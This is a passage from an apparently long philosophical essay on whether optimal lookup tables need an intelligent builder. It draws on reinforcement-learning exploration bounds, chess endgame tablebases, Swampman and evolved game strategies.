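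Later work has narrowed the range for the number of episodes needed. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, prove that H<sup>3</sup>N<sup>2</sup>M/ε<sup>2</sup> episodes are necessary, up to a constant, when the outcome probabilities can differ from step to step. Existing methods already match this bound, apart from logarithmic factors. With four states, two moves, ten steps and an accuracy of 0.1, it comes to 3.2 million episodes, compared with about 50 billion for the 2020 bound, leaving out constants and logarithms in both cases. Both figures are far above the eight steps that were enough for the row because they are worst-case guarantees for worlds with random outcomes.

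The extra factor of N also disappears in some settings. Ridel and Cohen show that the leading term in the amount of exploration needed drops to H<sup>3</sup>NM/ε<sup>2</sup> if the eventual goal will come from a fairly short list that the learner knows beforehand. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an earlier algorithm for this setting needs exploration that grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals. Preparing for both A and B therefore takes hardly more exploration than preparing for A. The main result of *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) is that learning without a goal is no harder than learning with one in linear worlds, where outcomes and rewards are linear functions of known features.

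Pursuing rewards can even be the slower way to learn. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) describes a world with a single well-hidden reward, where a standard reward-driven learner needs about 2<sup>H</sup> rounds of learning before it sees any reward. A large enough team that ignores rewards can learn how the same world works in H rounds.

The sceptic is right that a builder's goal can affect what it learns, but the goal doesn't limit what it is able to learn. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) treats the additional exploration as initial work that can benefit a learner across many later tasks. An agent that cares only about goal A may have no reason to do that work, and may remain ignorant of much that would matter for goal B.

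The theorem of Jin and colleagues assumes that the world has finitely many states and moves, and that the learner always sees which state it is in. The chances of each outcome may depend on the current state, the move and the time, but not on anything earlier. The same restriction applies to rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 at each step. The theorem also assumes that the learner starts afresh after every H steps, which is generous, since someone exploring a real cliff edge may fall and be unable to try again.

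### Goals that do not fit

Value iteration takes the goal as a list of numbers attached to states or moves, but such a list can't express every goal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of possible histories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no list of rewards can express. They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable list or determine that none exists.

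Suppose the task in the row is to pick a direction and stick to it, so that only "Left everywhere" and "Right everywhere" are acceptable. No reward line can single out these two tables. If a reward line made both optimal from every position, Left and Right would both be best moves at every position, so all 16 tables would be optimal, including the mixed ones.

Other goals depend on history. Suppose position 4 gives a reward only if the machine has already visited position 1. At position 2, the machine should go Left before that visit and Right after it, but a table with one entry for position 2 can store only one move. Counting "position 2, before the visit" and "position 2, after the visit" as different situations solves this. There are then seven situations, and value iteration works as before, without any new facts about the row.

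The number of histories this remedy must distinguish grows quickly as more of the past matters. If every earlier move could affect the reward, there would be 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, after 20 moves. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for leaving history-based rewards out of their study.

Enlarging the list of situations doesn't help with every goal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does happen. For instance, one might want a machine never to enter a place it couldn't leave, even if it would never try to leave. Reward functions therefore can't capture every goal, including some ordinary ones. A different builder might still serve these goals, but the guarantees for value iteration don't cover them.

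A family of goals can also have the right form even though no builder can solve all of them. Suppose position 4 gives a reward if a certain computer program eventually stops, and position 1 gives a reward if the program runs for ever. For any given program, the best table is either "Right everywhere" or "Left everywhere", and both are easy to write down. But Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, so no builder can choose the right table in every case. Claim (a) therefore holds for this whole family of goals, but claim (b) fails.

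Size is a more practical obstacle. Littman and colleagues point out that their efficiency guarantees assume a description that lists every state separately. A panel of 100 light switches takes one line to describe, but it has 2<sup>100</sup> states, about 10<sup>30</sup>, too many for anyone to complete a single sweep. A builder for a world that large needs shortcuts, and a shortcut that works well for one goal may work badly for its opposite.

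## Chess endgame tables for winning and for losing

A computer can solve some worlds that no person could solve by hand, ones larger than a row of four positions but smaller than a panel of 100 switches. Chess endgames are the best-known example. An endgame tablebase is a lookup table that covers every chess position with only a few pieces left and gives the result if both sides play perfectly. Chess players use tablebases every day. revoof explains in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* that the free chess server Lichess shows anyone analysing an endgame the table's result for each possible move. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, uses the same tables to choose which endgames to aim for.

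A tablebase lists results and distances, such as "won in 12 moves", but not the moves themselves. To choose a move, a program looks up every position it could move to and picks the best. This is only slightly more work than reading a move directly from the table.

### Working backwards from finished games

Bellman, who also devised value iteration, proposed in 1965 that a computer could solve endgames by working backwards from finished games. This is retrograde analysis. With a king and queen for White against a lone black king, it goes like this:

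1. List every legal arrangement of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing when there are no pawns, so fewer than 37,200 arrangements are enough.
2. Mark every position where Black is in checkmate as lost for Black.
3. From each of these, take back one white move. Every position this leads to is won for White, who can simply play the move again.
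4. From each newly won position, take back one black move. The earlier position is lost for Black only if all of Black's other moves lose too, so check each of them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, counting the half-moves (turns by one player), until a round marks nothing new.
6. Mark everything that remains as a draw.

For example, suppose the white king is on c5, the white queen on h7 and the black king on c8, with White to move. (The letter gives the column and the number gives the row.) Step 2 marks two checkmates with the white king on c6, one with the black king on b8 and the queen on b7, the other with the black king on d8 and the queen on d7. Step 3 moves the queen back to h7 in each and marks both new positions as won for White in one half-move. Step 4 moves the black king back to c8. Black can move only to b8 or d8 from there, and White wins after either, so this position is lost for Black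 in two half-moves. The next round moves the white king back to c5, which gives the example position. White wins it in three half-moves, starting with the king's move to c6.

Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the builder has to finish the smaller tables first. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board turns into a queen, rook, bishop or knight, so the builder also has to solve endings without pawns before endings with one pawn, then two, and so on.

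The method is closely related to the sweeps that solved the four-position row. Halbersma (2026) points out in *Tablebase suggestion* that repeated forward passes over a whole database of positions are value iteration. Retrograde analysis saves work by checking only positions one move away from those it has just marked. It also has to handle two players with opposite goals, so a single run computes perfect play for both goals.

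### Seven pieces, and a small part of eight

In August 2018, Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free tables for seven pieces, counting the kings. De Man had written the generator, Syzygy, and Guo ran it for five months on two machines, one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. According to revoof, there are 423,836,835,667,331 legal seven-piece positions, and the tables take up 18.4 terabytes. They use about 0.35 bits per position because many neighbouring entries are alike and compress well.

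With eight pieces there are about 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> legal positions, roughly 90 times as many as with seven. Lichess' *Op1* announced tables for 1.3% of them in February 2026. Marc Bourzutschky, who computed them, chose positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same column. Neither pawn can reach the far side without a capture, which leaves seven pieces, for which tables already exist. He could therefore skip the huge tables for eight pieces without pawns. About half of the eight-piece endings in real games have such a pair of pawns. The files take up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes) and were shipped across the Atlantic on three hard drives.

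Lichess considers a full eight-piece set "not on the horizon". De Man is writing a new eight-piece generator, which he described to Halbersma in February 2026. It divides each ending into 462 slices according to where the two kings stand, and needs only 19 in memory at a time. Even so, the largest eight-piece ending alone has 87 trillion positions.

### Tables for losing on purpose

In losing chess, also known as suicide chess or antichess, a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces. In the thread *Suicide chess tablebases (stalemated player wins)*, niklasf asked whether anyone could generate tables for this game. De Man, posting as syzygy, replied that he already had a working generator. Syzygy's instructions describe only ordinary chess, but its source code now includes generators for two versions of losing chess.

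The basic method stayed the same. The losing-chess generators also mark positions backwards from finished games, and they store the results and distances in the same two kinds of file. De Man had to change three other things:

- **The end of the game.** A player with no pieces left has won. If a player can take the opponent's last piece, the code scores the position as lost for that player, because the rules force the capture.
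- **Compulsory captures.** In losing chess, a player who can capture must do so. A program reading the table first looks for captures, and if there are any, it uses the best result among them and ignores the stored entry. With six pieces it must also try every quiet move that would force the opponent to capture.
- **The kings.** A king is an ordinary piece that can be captured, and a side may have several kings or none. The ordinary generator numbers positions in a way that relies on White always having a king, so losing chess needed its own numbering.

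The tables for losing are larger. For six pieces they take up 385 gigabytes, compared with 150 for ordinary chess.

Losing chess is a weaker test of the builder than the four-position row, where only the reward line changed, because it changes the rules as well as the goal. It probably has to change both. If ordinary chess kept its rules but the checkmated player won, retrograde analysis could handle the change by giving finished positions the opposite value. But nobody would deliver checkmate unless every legal move did so, and the table would probably consist almost entirely of draws. In losing chess, captures are compulsory, so a player can force an opponent to win material.

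The two versions of losing chess give a cleaner comparison, because the pieces move the same way in both and only the goal differs. The difference is in how they score stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move. In the international version, that player wins. The Free Internet Chess Server (FICS) uses another rule, which de Man's first generator followed. De Man expected that switching the generator to the international rule would take one line of code, although generating new five-piece tables would take days. He points out that the tables for endings without pawns are the same in both versions, because stalemate can't happen there.

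Tables for ordinary chess can also have different goals. Some lead to the fastest checkmate. Syzygy tables lead to the fastest capture or pawn move that keeps the win, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without either. A player following them may take a rook when another move would have led to checkmate sooner. The builder can make a table for any of these goals, provided the goal can be stated as a value for finished positions and a way of counting moves.

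### The programmer and the computation

The tables contain many results that experts did not know. Some of the clearest cases come from grandmasters' games that Lichess checked against the new eight-piece tables:

- Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew a game in 1976 after reaching a position that was won for White. Even with an engine's help, the win is hard to find.
- Peter Leko and Alexander Beliavsky reached an ending in 2000 that players would normally expect to be a draw because of the colour of Black's bishop. White could have won it.
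- In a famous ending from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, only one move, a bishop retreat to the corner, would have held the draw. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly. The table now gives the answer at once.

Other entries are wins so long that people struggle to understand them. In one seven-piece position, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) reports an eight-piece win that takes 584 moves, and describes such records as "hard-to-fathom". The fifty-move rule would make both draws in a real game, so their interest is theoretical, but they leave no doubt that nobody wrote these moves into the table.

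The programmer supplied the rules of chess, the values of finished positions and a procedure for working backwards. The computation determined the entries, so it is the table's builder, just as the route-finding program was the builder of the walker's card. De Man's ingenuity went into problems such as saving memory and compressing files. Someone who knew the rules but had never won a game could have written a correct, though slower, generator.

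The way the errors were found also separates the two. When niklasf tested the losing-chess tables, some of the distances did not match the generator's statistics. De Man traced most of the remaining errors to a bug that could affect 1,214 of the 4,830 tables with pawns. Both worked by comparing numbers and did not need to judge whether a position looked won, and de Man corrected the procedure.

Nobody had thought of the moves in the 584-move win, so by Block's test the competence behind it was never the programmer's. His verdict that the conversation machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers therefore doesn't apply to tablebases. Chollet could still credit de Man with finding a way to solve endgames, but that is a different skill from playing them well.

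The objection to the table argument still holds after this correction, because we can treat the computation, rather than the programmer, as the builder. A machine that only reads the table still has borrowed competence, since it relies on months of calculation that finished before its game began.

### Why the tables stop at a few pieces

Each piece added so far has multiplied the number of positions by about 90 or more. The growth beyond eight pieces soon leaves every possible storage device behind:

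| World | Situations | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Chess with seven pieces | 4.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 18.4 terabytes |
| Chess with eight pieces | 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> | About 2,000 terabytes (estimate) |
| All of chess | About 5 × 10<sup>44</sup> | About 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> terabytes at the seven-piece rate |
| A twenty-remark conversation in Basic English | 7.6 × 10<sup>585</sup> | More than the universe could hold |

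The figure for all of chess is based on a common estimate of the number of legal positions. If each bit could be stored in a single iron atom, the table would be an iron ball about 160 kilometres across.

The conversation figure comes from *GAZP vs. GLUT*. Yudkowsky allows ten words per remark, drawn from Basic English, a simplified vocabulary of 850 words. Twenty remarks contain 200 words, so there are 850<sup>200</sup> possible conversations. Storing only one reply to each remark, as in the variant of Block's machine, would reduce this to about 10<sup>293</sup> entries, still far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

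A game can sometimes be solved without a table of all its positions. In the thread niklasf started, the endgame researcher Guy Haworth mentions that losing chess is solved from its starting position, where White wins by moving the king's pawn one square. The proof must include a good answer to everything Black might do after that, but it can omit positions that arise only when White plays something else. It therefore doesn't help a player who starts from one of those positions, all of which an optimal table must cover.

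### When a program is shorter than any table

Choi's measure relies on a difference in growth: a table gets longer with each new case, while a program that calculates stays the same length. Harwood's *Ruling out lookup tables* uses this difference as a test. If a system answers more cases correctly than a table of its size could hold, it can't be just a table.

To make the test fair, Harwood gives the table the most efficient code possible. Suppose it has m cells, half for inputs and half for outputs, and that the ith distinct entry appears n<sub>i</sub> times. The codes must be unambiguous when they stand next to each other, which limits how many of them can be short. The best choice gives common entries shorter codes, with log<sub>2</sub>(m/n<sub>i</sub>) bits for the ith entry. The shortest possible table then has this length in bits:

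L = Σ n<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(m/n<sub>i</sub>)

Harwood's example is a program of a million bits that appears to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If all the inputs and outputs are different, the formula becomes m log<sub>2</sub> m, which reaches a million when m is about 63,000. About 31,500 correct answers are enough to rule out a table. They don't prove that the program computes the intended function, since it might compute another one that agrees on those cases.

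The formula is too strict for tablebases. It would require about 50 bits to identify each seven-piece position, or 2.6 petabytes in total, over a hundred times the size of the Syzygy tables. Syzygy doesn't need to store these identifiers because it keeps its entries in a fixed order. A program calculates an entry's location from the position itself, so the files need to hold only results. Syzygy still has an entry for each position, except those a program can resolve by quickly checking captures, and most people would call that a table.

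Syzygy's chess endgame tables grow much faster than the program that generates them. They take up about 0.9 gigabytes for up to five pieces, 150 gigabytes for six and 18.4 terabytes for seven. Storage grew more than a hundredfold with each added piece, while the generator needed only modest changes. The generator is therefore a far shorter description of perfect endgame play than the tables.

### Calculating during the game

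A short program is useful to a player only if it is also fast. The Syzygy generator would take five months to run, which is too slow to use before each move. Engines such as Stockfish instead look some moves ahead and estimate how good the resulting positions are, but they can miss wins this way. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes a winning position in which an engine without the right table shuffles its pieces for a hundred moves.

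In return, an engine has to analyse only the positions that come up in a game. De Man calculated that a thousand processor cores would need more than 20 years to search every position in one eight-piece ending, which has 64.5 trillion positions, for ten milliseconds each. A game that passed through fifty of those positions would need half a second of searching.

An engine also loses little strength without tables. Replying to Ajedrecista in the same thread, Jouni Uski posted the results of 50,000 fast games between Stockfish without tables and Stockfish with six-piece tables. The version without tables scored 49.82%, which is within the margin of error of an even score. Most games depend on positions with far more than six pieces, where both versions have to calculate their moves.

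The real world has vastly more situations than chess, and no one can list them in advance. A system that acts competently in it must therefore do much of its computing as it acts. An earlier process may still have supplied its program, as when a neural network learns to copy an engine's choices, so its competence could be partly borrowed. But a pure lookup table for the real world is only a logical possibility. That is enough to argue about which agents could exist in theory, but it gives almost no support to Armstrong's practical reading, on which people could actually build them.

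## Tables found by chance or by trying every possibility

An optimal table can exist without anything having calculated which actions are best. The objection to the table argument assumes that something must have done this calculation for every optimal table. That is true of the chess endgame tables, which took months of calculation to fill, and of the table for the four-position row, which took a few sweeps.

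### A proof that needs no builder

In a world with n situations and m possible actions in each, a table assigns one action to each situation, so there are m<sup>n</sup> possible tables. If a goal gives each table a numerical score, some table must have the highest score, because the number of tables is finite. Any table with that score is optimal.

The proof by merging cards showed a stronger result, that a single table is best from every starting point at once. But the short proof covers more goals, because the score doesn't have to be a sum of rewards. For example, it covers "pick a direction and stick to it", which no reward line for the row can express. If "Left everywhere" and "Right everywhere" each score 1 and the other 14 tables score 0, those two tie for best.

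The proof works only if the world is finite. If the machine's only action is to name a whole number, and its reward is that number, then for every table there is another that gives a larger number, so no table is best.

The proof shows that a best table exists among the m<sup>n</sup> possible tables, but it doesn't calculate any of that table's entries. Similarly, one of the possible tickets for next Saturday's lottery has the winning numbers, but knowing this doesn't help anyone win. So the objection's premise could still hold in another form, namely that something has to calculate before anyone can find the table or explain its success.

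### A table drawn at random

Suppose someone fills in the table for the row by tossing a coin at each position to choose Left or Right. All 16 possible tables are equally likely. Only "Right everywhere" is best for goal A, which rewards position 4, so the chance of getting it is 1 in 16. The chance of getting the best table for the opposite goal is also 1 in 16. If position 2 gives the reward, two tables tie for best, so the chance of getting one of them is 1 in 8.

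In general, if k of the tables are best, the chance of drawing one of them is k/m<sup>n</sup>, which falls very quickly as the world grows. With a million positions in the row, the chance of drawing "Right everywhere" is 1 divided by a number with about 300,000 digits.

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns odds like these into a scale. It takes the share of possibilities that do at least as well as the one achieved, and counts how many times 1 must be halved to reach that share. The answer is in bits, so odds of 1 in 16 are 4 bits. The 16 tables come out as follows for goal A, if each table's score is its total reward averaged over the four starting positions:

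| Score | Tables with this score | Chance of doing at least as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.28 | 1 | 1 in 16 | 4 |
| 7.25 | 1 | 2 in 16 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 in 16 | 2 |
| 4.75 | 1 | 5 in 16 | 1.7 |
| 3.68 | 1 | 6 in 16 | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 12 in 16 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 4 | 16 in 16 | 0 |

Yudkowsky treats a high figure as evidence that some optimising process was at work. Suppose an observer thinks coin tosses and value iteration are equally likely to have filled in a table. Value iteration always produces the best table, and coin tosses produce it one time in 16, so if the table is the best one, the odds are 16 to 1 that value iteration filled it in. For a row of 20 positions, the odds would be about a million to 1.

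A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that what matters is how likely each process was to produce the actual result, rather than one at least as good. For example, the table that scores 7.25 rates 3 bits, but value iteration would never have produced it, so this observer should conclude that it came from coin tosses.

### Yudkowsky's rule

*GAZP vs. GLUT* considers a table that behaves exactly like a human being and even writes papers about consciousness. Such a table is extremely improbable, and Yudkowsky's rule is to trace the improbability to its source. He compares this to a game the physicist Richard Feynman played as a boy with his father. A wind-up toy moves because of its spring, the spring is tight because the boy wound it, and the boy had the energy because he ate food that grew in the sun.

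Yudkowsky applies the rule to several accounts of where the table came from:

- **Somebody computed it from a description of a human brain.** The papers then come from a conscious mind. The table is like a mobile phone, which produces talk about consciousness because there is a person at the other end.
- **A random process produced it.** This amounts to filling a huge bin with every possible table and pulling one out. If whatever reached into the bin picked a humanlike table on purpose, the papers trace back to that chooser, which is probably conscious.
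- **A philosopher stipulates that the draw was pure luck.** The source is now the philosopher, who singled out this table from all the others. Readers contribute too, because they use their own minds to imagine what the table would say.

Yudkowsky then asks what would follow if someone drew such a table by luck. He thinks it would not be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. One commenter replied that he could accept a conscious table.

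### From consciousness to competence

Yudkowsky extends the rule beyond consciousness, saying that anyone who expects an arbitrary AI to behave well should explain how they picked its design from the huge space of possible designs. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to ability. An AI that could found and run innovative companies for years would not be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds good ones. The post argues that, in practice, the AI must either search for actions that lead to outcomes it wants or have learned to imitate skilled humans. If the AI were a lookup table, the searching or imitating would have to happen before it acted, and would be traceable to a builder.

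So the rule works for competence as evidence of a builder, since an excellent table for a large world almost certainly had one. It works less well for deciding what a lucky table lacks. By Yudkowsky's account, a lucky talking table lacks consciousness, but a lucky table for goal A still succeeds. It brings the machine to position 4 from everywhere in the row, every time, and would get exactly the same score on Legg and Hutter's measure as the identical table from value iteration. Its competence isn't borrowed either, because no earlier calculation explains it and there is no builder to credit.

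Speaking of competence may seem odd when the table came from coin tosses. The philosopher Ernest Sosa defines a competence as "a disposition to succeed with a certain aim" and contrasts it with luck. In *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly*, Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling discuss his example of a swimmer in the open sea who picks one of 360 directions at random and happens to reach land. Sosa grants the swimmer a minimal degree of competence. Buhr and colleagues find this puzzling because his account was supposed to exclude luck.

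But if the swimmer writes the direction on a card, anyone who follows it from the same spot in similar conditions will also reach land. Their success is no accident, even though the card was right by luck. A lucky table likewise has a stable disposition to succeed, although Sosa doesn't count every such disposition as a competence.

The rule also gives a different result when a philosopher merely stipulates the table. Readers can imagine what a talking table would say because they can talk. But if a philosopher says "take the optimal table for seven-piece chess endings", the description is exact even though neither the philosopher nor the readers could supply the moves. When the reward depends on whether a computer program ever stops, someone can describe the best table although no general procedure could find it. Tracing the table back to the person who described it therefore doesn't show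 any competence at the task. This helps the table argument a little, since an existence argument only has to describe its example.

### Swampman

Swampman is the best-known accidental being in philosophy. In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Davidson (1987) imagines lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

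Davidson thinks Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them. He thinks it also can't mean anything by the word "house", because it never learned the word from houses or from people who talk about them. He doubts that it has any thoughts. In a footnote, he adds that an accidental creature could think, but would first need time to build up a history of interacting with the world.

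If somebody gives Swampman a new sum, his brain will go through whatever steps Davidson's would have gone through, whereas a lucky table can only return an answer it already stores. This makes him more like an accidental builder than an accidental table. Accidental builders can also be far more likely than accidental tables. The chance that coin tosses produce a particular 10,000-bit program is 1 in 2<sup>10,000</sup>, vastly greater than the 1 in 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> chance that they produce a particular table for a million positions. A program of that length could easily hold value iteration and a description of the row.

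Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, denies more than Davidson does. In 1984 she had described a similar accidental double and concluded that it would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes, because it lacked the right evolutionary history. In her view, parts of the body have functions because of what they did for ancestors. Swampman has no ancestors, so nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly, and thinking is no more its function than serving as food would be.

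These views matter for claim (c), that an intelligent agent can have any final goal as its own. If Millikan is right, an accidental agent has no goals, so it could not be an example of an intelligent agent with a strange final goal. On Davidson's view, the agent would have to live for a while before it could be an example. If goals depend only on present structure, it could be one from the start.

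Millikan also asks whether the dispute is merely verbal. She recalls William James's story of campers who argued over whether a man had gone round a squirrel. The man had circled the tree, but the squirrel had kept moving so that it always faced him. Going round an animal normally means both circling its position and passing its front, sides and back, but the man had done only the first. Whether to call a lucky table "competent" might be a similar choice of words.

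Her answer is that a kind is real if there is a good reason why studying some members tells us about others. We can learn about humans in general by studying a few because all humans share an ancestry. Swampman resembles one human by coincidence, so the science of human psychology doesn't cover him. The same test separates lucky tables from built ones. If value iteration has produced an excellent table for goal A, there is good reason to expect it to produce one for goal B. If coin tosses have produced the table for goal A, the chance that the next draw is best for goal B is still 1 in 16.

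### Scoring all sixteen tables

A builder can also find the best table without luck, by simulating all 16 from every starting position, adding up each table's rewards and keeping the one with the highest total. For goal A, three steps from each of the four starts are enough to single out "Right everywhere", so the search takes 16 × 4 × 3 = 192 simulated moves.

This exhaustive builder needs a scorer based on the goal and a model of the row to predict where each move leads. It could work without the model if someone let it try each table in the real row. It never compares the moves at position 2 to find the better one, or works backwards from the reward. To serve goal B, it needs only a different scorer.

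Trying every table takes an enormous amount of computation in any larger world. In a row of 20 positions, value iteration needs 19 sweeps of 100 operations, or 1,900 operations in total. The exhaustive builder must simulate about a million tables from each of 20 starting positions for 19 steps, or roughly 400 million moves. Each additional position doubles the number of tables.

Whether such a builder is intelligent again depends on the definition. The builder predicts what each table would do and chooses by the results, so it arguably meets Bostrom's definition. *Measuring Optimization Power* defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and the exhaustive builder works in many domains but is about as inefficient as a builder can be. Dennett's proposal to rule out explosively growing searches would exclude it too. Most people would probably say that someone who checks every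 possibility has no idea how to solve the problem.

If a builder that tries every possibility isn't intelligent, those who object that the table's competence is borrowed can credit the builder only with the work of searching. The competence is still borrowed, but it comes from that tedious work rather than from intelligence.

The charge of circular reasoning also fails for finite worlds. A builder that tries every possible table works for every goal that a program can score, including goals that no reward line expresses, and showing this requires no assumptions about intelligence.

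This doesn't help defenders of the table argument much. The orthogonality thesis is about intelligent agents, so if neither the table nor its builder is intelligent, the example doesn't show intelligence combined with a strange goal. Unless defenders define intelligence as success, they need a builder that does something cleverer than trying every possibility.

### Outplaying the designer

In 1952 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, argued that a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He was answering the objection that a machine contains only what its designer put into it, and so can't have more chess skill than the designer. Ashby separated the supply of possible ways to play from the selection among them. A random source can supply ways to play, including some that would never have occurred to the designer, and the machine keeps whichever ones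 win. A designer who can recognise a win but is poor at achieving one can therefore build a machine that plays better than the designer does. Natural selection works in a similar way on random mutations.

Later experiments did this with real lookup tables. Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always scores higher in a single round, but both players score lower if both defect than if both cooperate. Each table had 64 entries, one for every possible history of the last three rounds, and six more to start the game. That makes 2<sup>70</sup> possible tables, about 10<sup>21</sup>. A computer that had checked 100 a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4% of them.

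Axelrod instead began with 20 random tables and played each against eight strategies chosen to represent the entries in an earlier tournament. Tables with higher scores produced more "offspring", each combining entries from two parents with a few random changes. After 50 generations and at most 1,000 tables, the typical table did as well as Tit for Tat, the simple strategy that had won the tournament. In 11 of 40 runs it did substantially better. These tables defected on the first move as a test of which opponents could be exploited, then established mutual cooperation with most of the rest, which none of the submitted strategies could do.

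The winning tables were not optimal, as far as anyone knows, and Axelrod thought they would probably do poorly against other opponents. But they beat the best human entry in the setting he had bred them for.

In a lecture for the teaching site Complexity Explorer, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compared selection with her own design, using a simulated robot called Robby that collects empty cans on a grid of 100 squares. Robby sees only his own square and its four neighbours, and has no memory. His table assigns one of seven actions to each of 243 situations, so there are 7<sup>243</sup> possible tables, or about 10<sup>205</sup>. He gets 10 points for a can, loses 1 for trying to pick one up where there is none, and loses 5 for hitting a wall (Fletcher, 2010, *Exploring Complexity In Science and Technology*).

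Mitchell wrote the simplest sensible table she could think of, in which Robby picks up a can if there is one where he is, otherwise moves to a neighbouring can, and otherwise moves at random. It averaged 346 points out of about 500. A table bred from 200 random ones averaged 486. She explains part of the difference in another Complexity Explorer lecture. When Robby is in the middle of a row of cans, with her table he picks up the nearest one and goes one way, after which he can't see the cans on the other side. With the bred table, he leaves the middle can in place, where it marks the way back.

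Mitchell had never thought of that trick, so by Block's test it was not hers. It isn't obvious that anyone or anything else thought of it, because the procedure scored tables, mixed them and changed entries at random, but never represented a can as a marker.

The designer still contributes a good deal. Mitchell chose what Robby could sense and do, built the world where the tables were tested, and decided how many points each result was worth. Those points defined the goal, sometimes in ways she would not have wanted. In the tenth generation of one run, the best table made Robby stand still, because that avoided the walls. But the knowledge of which actions work came from the trials, and it accounts for most of the improbability of the final table.

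*Measuring Optimization Power* suggests why people tend to give the designer all the credit. When they can see a short program that produces many solutions, they judge all the solutions together as no more impressive than writing the program. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did their work once, but the machine still had to find good moves in every game.

Selection also makes progress only if partly right tables score better than entirely wrong ones, a condition that exhaustive search doesn't need. Goal A in the row meets this condition, as its range of scores from 0 to 9.28 shows. If a goal instead gave 1 point to a single one of Axelrod's tables and 0 to all the others, breeding would be no better than drawing at random, and a builder that tried every table in turn would need about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> attempts on average to find the right one.

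## What a finished table shows without its builder

A table looks the same whether it came from selection, value iteration or coin tosses. Suppose someone opens a drawer and finds a table for the four-position row. It lists Right at every position, and nobody knows where it came from. The finder may still hope to learn from it what the row is like, what the table's builder wanted, and whether the table would keep working if the row changed.

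### Information about the world

Suppose the finder doesn't know what Left and Right do, but knows that this table is best for goal A, which rewards position 4. The finder can then infer that Right is the better move at each position, which rules out every world where Left is better somewhere.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much an observer learns in this way. They consider worlds with n states and m actions, where each action may have several possible results. At first the observer treats every possible set of probabilities for these results as equally likely. The observer then learns which table is best for a known reward function, and gains exactly

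n log<sub>2</sub> m bits

of information about the world. One bit halves the possibilities. The row has four positions and two moves, so its table gives 4 × log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 4 bits and leaves a sixteenth of the possible worlds. The walker's card, with ten junctions and three turns at each, would give about 15.8 bits.

The proof exchanges what two actions do:

1. Pick two tables, such as "Right everywhere" and a second one that differs only in listing Left at position 2.
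2. Take any world and exchange the effects of Left and Right at position 2.
3. In the new world, the second table moves the machine exactly as "Right everywhere" did in the old one, so it earns the same total. Every other table also has a partner that earns what it used to earn. If "Right everywhere" was best in the old world, the second table must be best in the new one.
4. Making the exchange again restores the old world. The exchange only trades places between some of the probabilities, so it can't enlarge or shrink a set of worlds. The two tables are therefore best in equal shares of all possible worlds.

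The same argument works for any two tables, so each of the 16 is best in a sixteenth of the worlds. With m<sup>n</sup> tables, learning which one is best leaves 1/m<sup>n</sup> of the worlds, and the logarithm of m<sup>n</sup> is n log m.

Ties could invalidate this result, so the proof also has to show that they are rare. The difference between two tables' totals is a real analytic function of the probabilities, which means it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. It can't be zero everywhere, because Harwood and colleagues can construct a world where the totals differ. In that world every move scatters the machine at random, except that at one position where the tables disagree, the first table's move leads straight to the position with the highest reward.

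Worlds without randomness are among those with no volume, and ties are common in them. In the row, two tables tie when position 2 gives the reward. A smaller case has two positions, two moves and a reward at position 2. If each move leads to a definite position, there are 16 such worlds. In 12 of them, both moves lead to the same place from at least one position, so at least two tables tie for best. If a coin toss decides which of the tied tables the observer sees, the observer gains 1 bit on average, although the formula gives 2.

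### What the figure depends on

The observer must have no opinion about which action does what, in the sense that relabelling the actions leaves their beliefs unchanged, but they need not treat all worlds as equally likely. An observer who suspects that Right leads to the right will learn less. For example, if they give "Right everywhere" an even chance of being best and divide the rest equally among the other 15 tables, learning which table is best gives them about 3 bits on average. An observer who already has a map of the row learns nothing, because the map determines the best table. Harwood and colleagues prove that no set of beliefs can make the gain larger than n log m.

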